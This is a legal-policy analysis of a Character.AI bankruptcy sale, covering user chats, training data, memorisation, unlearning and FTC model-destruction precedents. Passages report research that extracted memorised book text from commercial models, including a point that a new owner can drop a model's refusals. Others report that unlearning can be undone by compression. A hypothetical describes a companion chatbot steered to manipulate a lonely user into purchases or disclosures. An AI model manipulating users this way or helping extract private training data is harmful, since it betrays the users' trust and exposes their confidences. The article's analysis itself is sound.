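The U.S. Trustee wanted an ombudsman to consider health data, minors' data and "any information users would reasonably expect to be private", according to Smalley. That describes what people tell a companion much better than the definition of PII does, and it would cover Dana's plan to leave her husband. The ombudsman can review the chats whether or not they count as PII, so the definition may matter little in this case.

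The Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information (PII) does not include stored conversations, and this omission could matter more in a later bankruptcy. A company could delete its users' names and contact details, sell the remaining text and argue that the Code's special rule for PII did not apply. Congress could prevent this by adding stored conversations to the definition, as the Don't Sell My DNA Act would do for genetic information. Until then, a judge who wants to protect chats should name them in the sale order, since a condition that covers only "PII" might leave them out.

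### Reasons to worry less about chats

Much of what people write on Character.AI is invented. Zhang and colleagues found dark or risky role-play, involving illegal or taboo scenarios, in 30.7% of the donated sessions. Treating those scenes as evidence of what the users had done would often be a mistake, as with Dana's murder confession. Genetic test results can also contain errors, but customers don't invent them.

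Fiction and fact often appear in the same conversation. If 80.3% of sessions included support-seeking and 68.0% included romantic role-play, at least 48.3% included both. A buyer who dismissed the role-play sessions as harmless would also dismiss many real confidences. Fiction can also harm users. A leaked sexual role-play would embarrass most users even if everyone knew it was invented, and the new owner could receive a risk score based on a crime story without the story that explains it.

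Some chats also become less sensitive with time. Once Dana has moved and her husband knows where she is, her plan is no longer a secret. DNA clearly stays sensitive for longer. State attorneys general warned in the 23andMe case that a company could still hold a customer's genome long after later generations of the family had died. But a chat about childhood abuse, an affair or a crime can be as damaging after 20 years as on the day someone wrote it.

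DNA also reveals information about more of a person's relatives than a chat does, because a chat exposes only the people its author mentions, and only from the author's point of view. Still, family and friends were among the most common subjects of personal disclosures to ChatGPT, and a chat can expose colleagues and former partners, about whom a genome reveals nothing.

Some users want to keep their characters, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* gives uninterrupted access to chat histories as the reason for transferring user information. This is a serious reason, since Namvarpour and colleagues found that people could feel grief, guilt or distress over a companion even though they knew it was artificial. Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close relationships were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and tended to disclose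 slightly more. The users who would miss their histories most may therefore also be harmed most if those histories leak.

This conflict is easier to resolve for people who still use the service. They could see a notice at login and decide whether to keep their chats. For idle accounts, Smirks and Pangs could lock the chats until the user returned, as TTAM agreed to do for some Alaskans' DNA, and delete them after a set period. People who came back in time would find their characters as they left them, and the company could not use the chats of people who had forgotten about the site.

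Some people also seem to put a low price on their chats. Karnam and colleagues paid participants $5 for their conversation histories, which covered almost two years on average. Smirks and Pangs is bidding about a third of that per adult US account, or roughly $1.70, counting its whole bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. But the participants knew who would receive the data and why. The researchers explained the risks, got explicit consent, and promised not to share the conversations with third parties and to delete them within three years of finishing the project. People who accept $5 on those terms may still object to a sale to an investment fund they have never heard of.

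### A buyer that runs the characters

The Consumer Federation of America warned the court that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit users' chats, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026). A data broker that bought only the records would have no need to keep users happy, and could copy and resell the chats for years. Most users would never know the broker had them. Buyers want personal records even without the business that produced them. Smalley reported that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train AI models.

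Smirks and Pangs plans to run the platform, so it has some reason to behave better. If users learned that it was selling their conversations, many would leave, and it would lose subscription and advertising revenue it had paid to acquire. It would also use at least some of the data as users intended, to let a character remember them.

But an operator, unlike a data broker, can talk to the users. RadioShack's buyer could send customers a leaflet, and they would know it was advertising. Character.AI's buyer could have Dana's detective recommend a paid subscription on a night when she was lonely, or ask about her finances because an advertiser wanted to know. She might not realise that the detective had a new owner with different aims. Her answers would also add to the record, whereas a broker's copy would end on the day of the sale.

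Karnam and colleagues found some evidence that people follow a chatbot's lead. Over the period they studied, the share of conversations in which participants took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions or follow-up questions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Many of those suggestions were probably harmless, such as an offer to add more detail, and agreeing to one is very different from buying something or revealing a secret. But the increase still shows that a company can change how a chatbot steers conversations and that users will often go along with it.

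AI models can also retain personal data from the chats used to train them, as Jones points out, so an operator that gets the models may keep some of that data even if it deletes the chats.

A ban on resale, like the one RadioShack's buyer accepted, would remove most of the danger from data brokers, but it would not stop Smirks and Pangs from using Dana's history to influence her through the detective. To prevent that, the sale order would have to limit how the characters can use old chats. For example, it could let them draw on a user's story in conversation but prohibit using it for advertising or to sell subscriptions.

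## Whether AI models can be sold apart from the chats that trained them

Smirks and Pangs is buying Character.AI's models as well as its chats. According to Rijo, the schedule of assets filed in November covered all the company's AI models and their weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Character.AI acknowledges in its training documentation, cited by Jones, that it trains its models on users' interactions, which may contain personal information. If the company withholds a teenager's chats but sells a model trained on them, the buyer may still receive some of what the teenager wrote.

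This makes little difference for most adults, because the buyer will get their chats anyway. It matters for people whose chats the buyer won't get, such as minors and users who deleted their accounts.

A company can legally sell a model without the data behind it. In *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, the law firm Baker Donelson treats weights and training datasets as separate assets whose ownership must be determined separately. Removing users' data from the model itself is technically difficult because a model doesn't store each user's data separately, whereas RadioShack could delete columns from a table.

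### How a chat gets into a model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler outlines how AI companies turn raw data into a trained model. With chats, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The company copies chats into a training dataset.
2. Software cleans the copies, for example by removing spam and some personal details.
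3. People or software label some exchanges, for instance by marking good replies.
4. A training program has the model predict the next word of a chat and compares the prediction with the word that actually came next. It then adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely, and repeats this an enormous number of times.
5. The company puts the finished model into service. The model no longer needs the dataset.

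A company can train its own model on its users' chats, or use the chats to adapt a model that another company has already trained, which is called fine-tuning. Character.AI said in August 2024 that it would make greater use of other companies' models alongside its own.

A character can remember a particular user without any change to the model's weights. When Dana, the invented user from the previous section, returns to her detective, software can retrieve her earlier messages and feed them to the model with her new one. If she deletes her history, the character loses that memory, but the weights stay the same and a copy of her chats may remain in the training dataset. Jones reports that the company is also offering its training datasets for sale or licence, so a court order that excludes someone's chats would need to cover those copies.

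Users in the UK and the European Economic Area can opt out of having their chats used for training, according to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, a summary of the company's terms. The opt-out applies only to what they write afterwards. The summary lists no such setting for Americans.

### How much text models memorise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *How do you use personal data in model training* that models "do not store text like a database" and instead learn general patterns. This fairly describes how weights work, but models can still reproduce some training text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. It happens when training makes one passage by far the most likely continuation of the words before it, and it is more common in larger models and with text that appears many times in the data.

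A model cannot memorise everything. In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. By that estimate, a model with 10 billion weights could hold about 36 billion bits. Split equally among 21 million accounts, that would be about 1,700 bits each, enough for a few hundred words at most, even with excellent compression. By comparison, the people who donated their Character.AI chats to Zhang and colleagues averaged nearly 2,000 messages each.

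But some texts take up more of a model's capacity than others. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. The models had memorised little of most other books.

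In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered much of the same novel almost word for word from some commercial models. They extracted 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure does not show how much of the book its weights contain. A new owner of the weights would not have to keep such refusals in place.

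Private chats should be much harder to recover than a famous novel, because the novel appears on the internet in many copies and excerpts, while Dana wrote each of her messages once. The details she repeated, such as her sister's city, are most at risk, especially if the company trained on the same chats several times. None of these experiments tested Character.AI's models, so they show that memorisation is possible but not how common it is in those models.

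Removing personal information from the chats before training reduces the risk. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets. Software can find a telephone number fairly easily, but it could miss Dana's plan to leave her husband because the plan looks much like the rest of her detective story.

### Removing data from a trained model

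A company that wants to remove someone's chats from a model has several options, and the cheaper ones are less reliable.

| Method | What the company does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Trains a new model without the chats | Expensive, and the company must find every copy of the chats |
| Partial retraining | Retrains only the parts of the system that used the chats | The company must have divided up the data before training |
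| Unlearning | Adjusts the finished model so that it stops producing the material | Some of the material may remain in the weights |
| Output filter | Blocks the material when it appears in a reply | The weights do not change, and a new owner can turn the filter off |

Researchers test unlearning by checking whether the model still produces the material or answers questions about it. They may also compare the model with one that was never trained on the data. A stricter test is to change the model slightly and see whether the material comes back.

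Many methods fail that test. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after the researchers compressed them. Companies routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, so a buyer could accidentally undo the removal.

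In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to remove facts from language models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. They tested the models on the other removed facts, which the models could not have worked out from the first set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

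Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that, even with full retraining, removing some people's personal details from the training data could lead a model to memorise other people's. A company would therefore also have to test the retrained model, checking for the details of people still in the training data as well as those it had removed.

### The request to exclude models

On 20 November, the attorneys general asked Judge Shannon to exclude both sensitive data and models trained on it from the sale. The Illinois Attorney General mentions only the data in his public summary of the objection, but the request about models could affect the sale more. Most of the sessions in Zhang and colleagues' study involved emotional or social support, so a model trained on an ordinary sample of chats was almost certainly trained on sensitive ones. The request could therefore cover every model trained on users'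 chats.

The company may have the information needed to narrow it. Jones reports that, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied. The records might show that some models were trained without chats, or that the company removed minors' chats before training others. They would be less useful for finding children who had lied about their age.

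The company's statements to the buyer on privacy and consent expire at closing, as Rijo reported, so the states have good reason to ask for the records before then. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until someone has examined the records. He also asks whether the company trained its models on the chats of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide and whose mother sued the company in 2024. She and the company settled without a public answer to that question.

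### Kentucky's allegation

Before the bankruptcy, Kentucky accused the company of training on young children's chats without their parents' consent. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in state court on 8 January, alleges that children under 13 told chatbots their names, ages, preferences, and details about their feelings and health. It alleges that the company also used these disclosures to earn subscription revenue.

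Kentucky also accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune the model and of concealing its use of children's data. If Character.AI started training on chats it had collected under a stricter policy, the complaint would resemble the FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning. But a company that clearly told users from the start that it trained on their chats would have a good defense, at least against claims involving adults.

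The state blacked out passages of the public complaint that draw on documents the company had marked confidential, so some of the evidence may be in those passages.

Kentucky asked the court to stop the alleged violations, impose penalties of $2,000 for each wilful violation and make the defendants give up their gains. It did not specifically ask the court to order any model destroyed. That omission weakens the states' position now, because a judge in Kentucky's lawsuit would have had much more time to consider the evidence.

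### The FTC orders

The attorneys general support their request with two settlements in which the FTC had companies destroy models.

In 2021 the FTC brought a case under section 5 of the FTC Act against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but that for many users it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also allegedly promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them, and used some users' photos to develop face-recognition technology for other businesses.

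Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and face data it had created without users' express consent. It also had to destroy any models or algorithms developed with biometric information from its Ever app. The loss was limited because the company had already closed the app and said it had released a newer face-recognition model that did not use Ever users' data.

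The case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo is closer to Kentucky's. The companies offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. In 2022 the government alleged that they had collected data from children under 13 without properly notifying parents and getting their consent, as COPPA requires. Some users first claimed to be at least 13 and later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, but could still use the app.

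WW and Kurbo paid a $1.5 million penalty and deleted data they had collected unlawfully. They also had to destroy any models or algorithms they had built with personal information collected from children under 13 through the Kurbo programme.

Both orders covered models that the companies had built only partly with the forbidden data. The same rule could require the destruction of a Character.AI model trained on millions of adults' chats because the dataset also contained one 11-year-old's. That would be harsh, but a more lenient rule would let a company keep what it gained from unlawful training as long as it mixed in enough lawful data.

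WW is a useful precedent for models trained on young children's chats, but Everalbum is a weaker one for models trained on adults' chats. Everalbum misled people about face recognition, whereas Character.AI discloses that it trains on chats. The states would have to show that users did not get this information when they wrote the chats, or that other promises, such as the chatbot therapist's, misled them about it.

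### Why a settlement differs from a bankruptcy sale

The companies the FTC pursued agreed to destroy their models to settle their cases, and no judge ruled after a trial that they had broken the law. In Delaware, the states are asking Judge Shannon to impose a similar loss on a company that has not agreed to it. He has two days scheduled for both sales, and he would have to decide what the company trained each model on and whether that was legal.

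Everalbum and WW also bore the losses from their own conduct. If Shannon excludes Character.AI's models from the sale, the losses will fall mainly on the company's creditors, who did not choose how the models were trained. Those creditors include Kentucky and may include families whose children the chatbots allegedly harmed.

Excluding the models from a sale also wouldn't destroy them. Character Technologies would still own them and could try to sell them to someone else later. If the states want the models destroyed, they need an order that requires it.

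COPPA lets a state attorney general seek an injunction, damages and other appropriate relief in federal district court, and bankruptcy does not generally halt such cases. A lawsuit would allow time to examine the training records. But it would probably continue long after the sale closed, and a judgment against Character Technologies would not automatically bind the new owner of its models.

### The case for selling the models

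The company can object that no court has found its training unlawful. Kentucky has made serious allegations, but a judge who excluded every model from the sale because of them would be giving the state, before any trial, much of what it could hope to win.

The models may also be worth a lot to creditors. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *The New Distressed Asset* that training data and fine-tuned models are often a failed AI company's most valuable assets, but also calls them "legally radioactive." Rijo reported that Character.AI had failed to find a buyer before the bankruptcy. If Smirks and Pangs withdrew over the models, the backup bidder might do the same.

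It is hard to estimate how much creditors would lose, because the buyer is paying one price for the whole platform. A new owner could run the characters on other companies' models, some of which are free to download, but those models lack Character.AI's fine-tuning for role-play. That fine-tuning is probably also the part that depends most on users' chats, which is a problem for the states' proposal.

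If Character.AI fine-tuned another company's model, the owner could return to the original model and train it again without the excluded chats. This would cost far less than building a large model from scratch, which can cost many millions of dollars. But the owner would need people to choose the data, run the training and test the result, and most of those who knew how have gone to Disney. The work is very unlikely to be finished by the end of December.

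Users might lose something too, because a character can keep its chat history and still seem like a different person if a new model writes its replies. When Replika, another companion app, changed how its chatbots behaved in 2023, many users were deeply upset. But companies regularly replace their models, so even a sale that included Character.AI's current models wouldn't guarantee that users could keep using them.

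These are good reasons not to exclude every model in December, but weaker reasons to let the buyer keep all of them permanently. The buyer could run the existing models while it trained replacements, and retire any linked in the records to young children's chats. Users would keep their characters in the meantime, and the buyer could spread the cost over several months.

### What the December deal does about models

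The sale still includes the models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company excluded under-18 users' "associated data" but did not mention models it may have trained on that data. The phrase could reasonably cover copies of minors' chats in a training dataset, but it would be hard to read it as covering the weights of a model trained on data from millions of people.

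Even a court order excluding the models from the sale would not necessarily cover every copy of the technology. The Kentucky Attorney General cites an agreement, announced in August 2024, to license Character.AI's language model to Google. Disney's licence is less of a concern because it does not include finished models.

Shannon could further protect minors without deciding now whether the training was legal. He could require the company to give the ombudsman its training records before the sale closes, and require the buyer to preserve them afterwards. He could also state in the sale order that regulators may still seek to make a model's new owner delete it. Otherwise, Smirks and Pangs might argue that its protection from liability for "any user interactions" before closing also covers what the models learned from those interactions.
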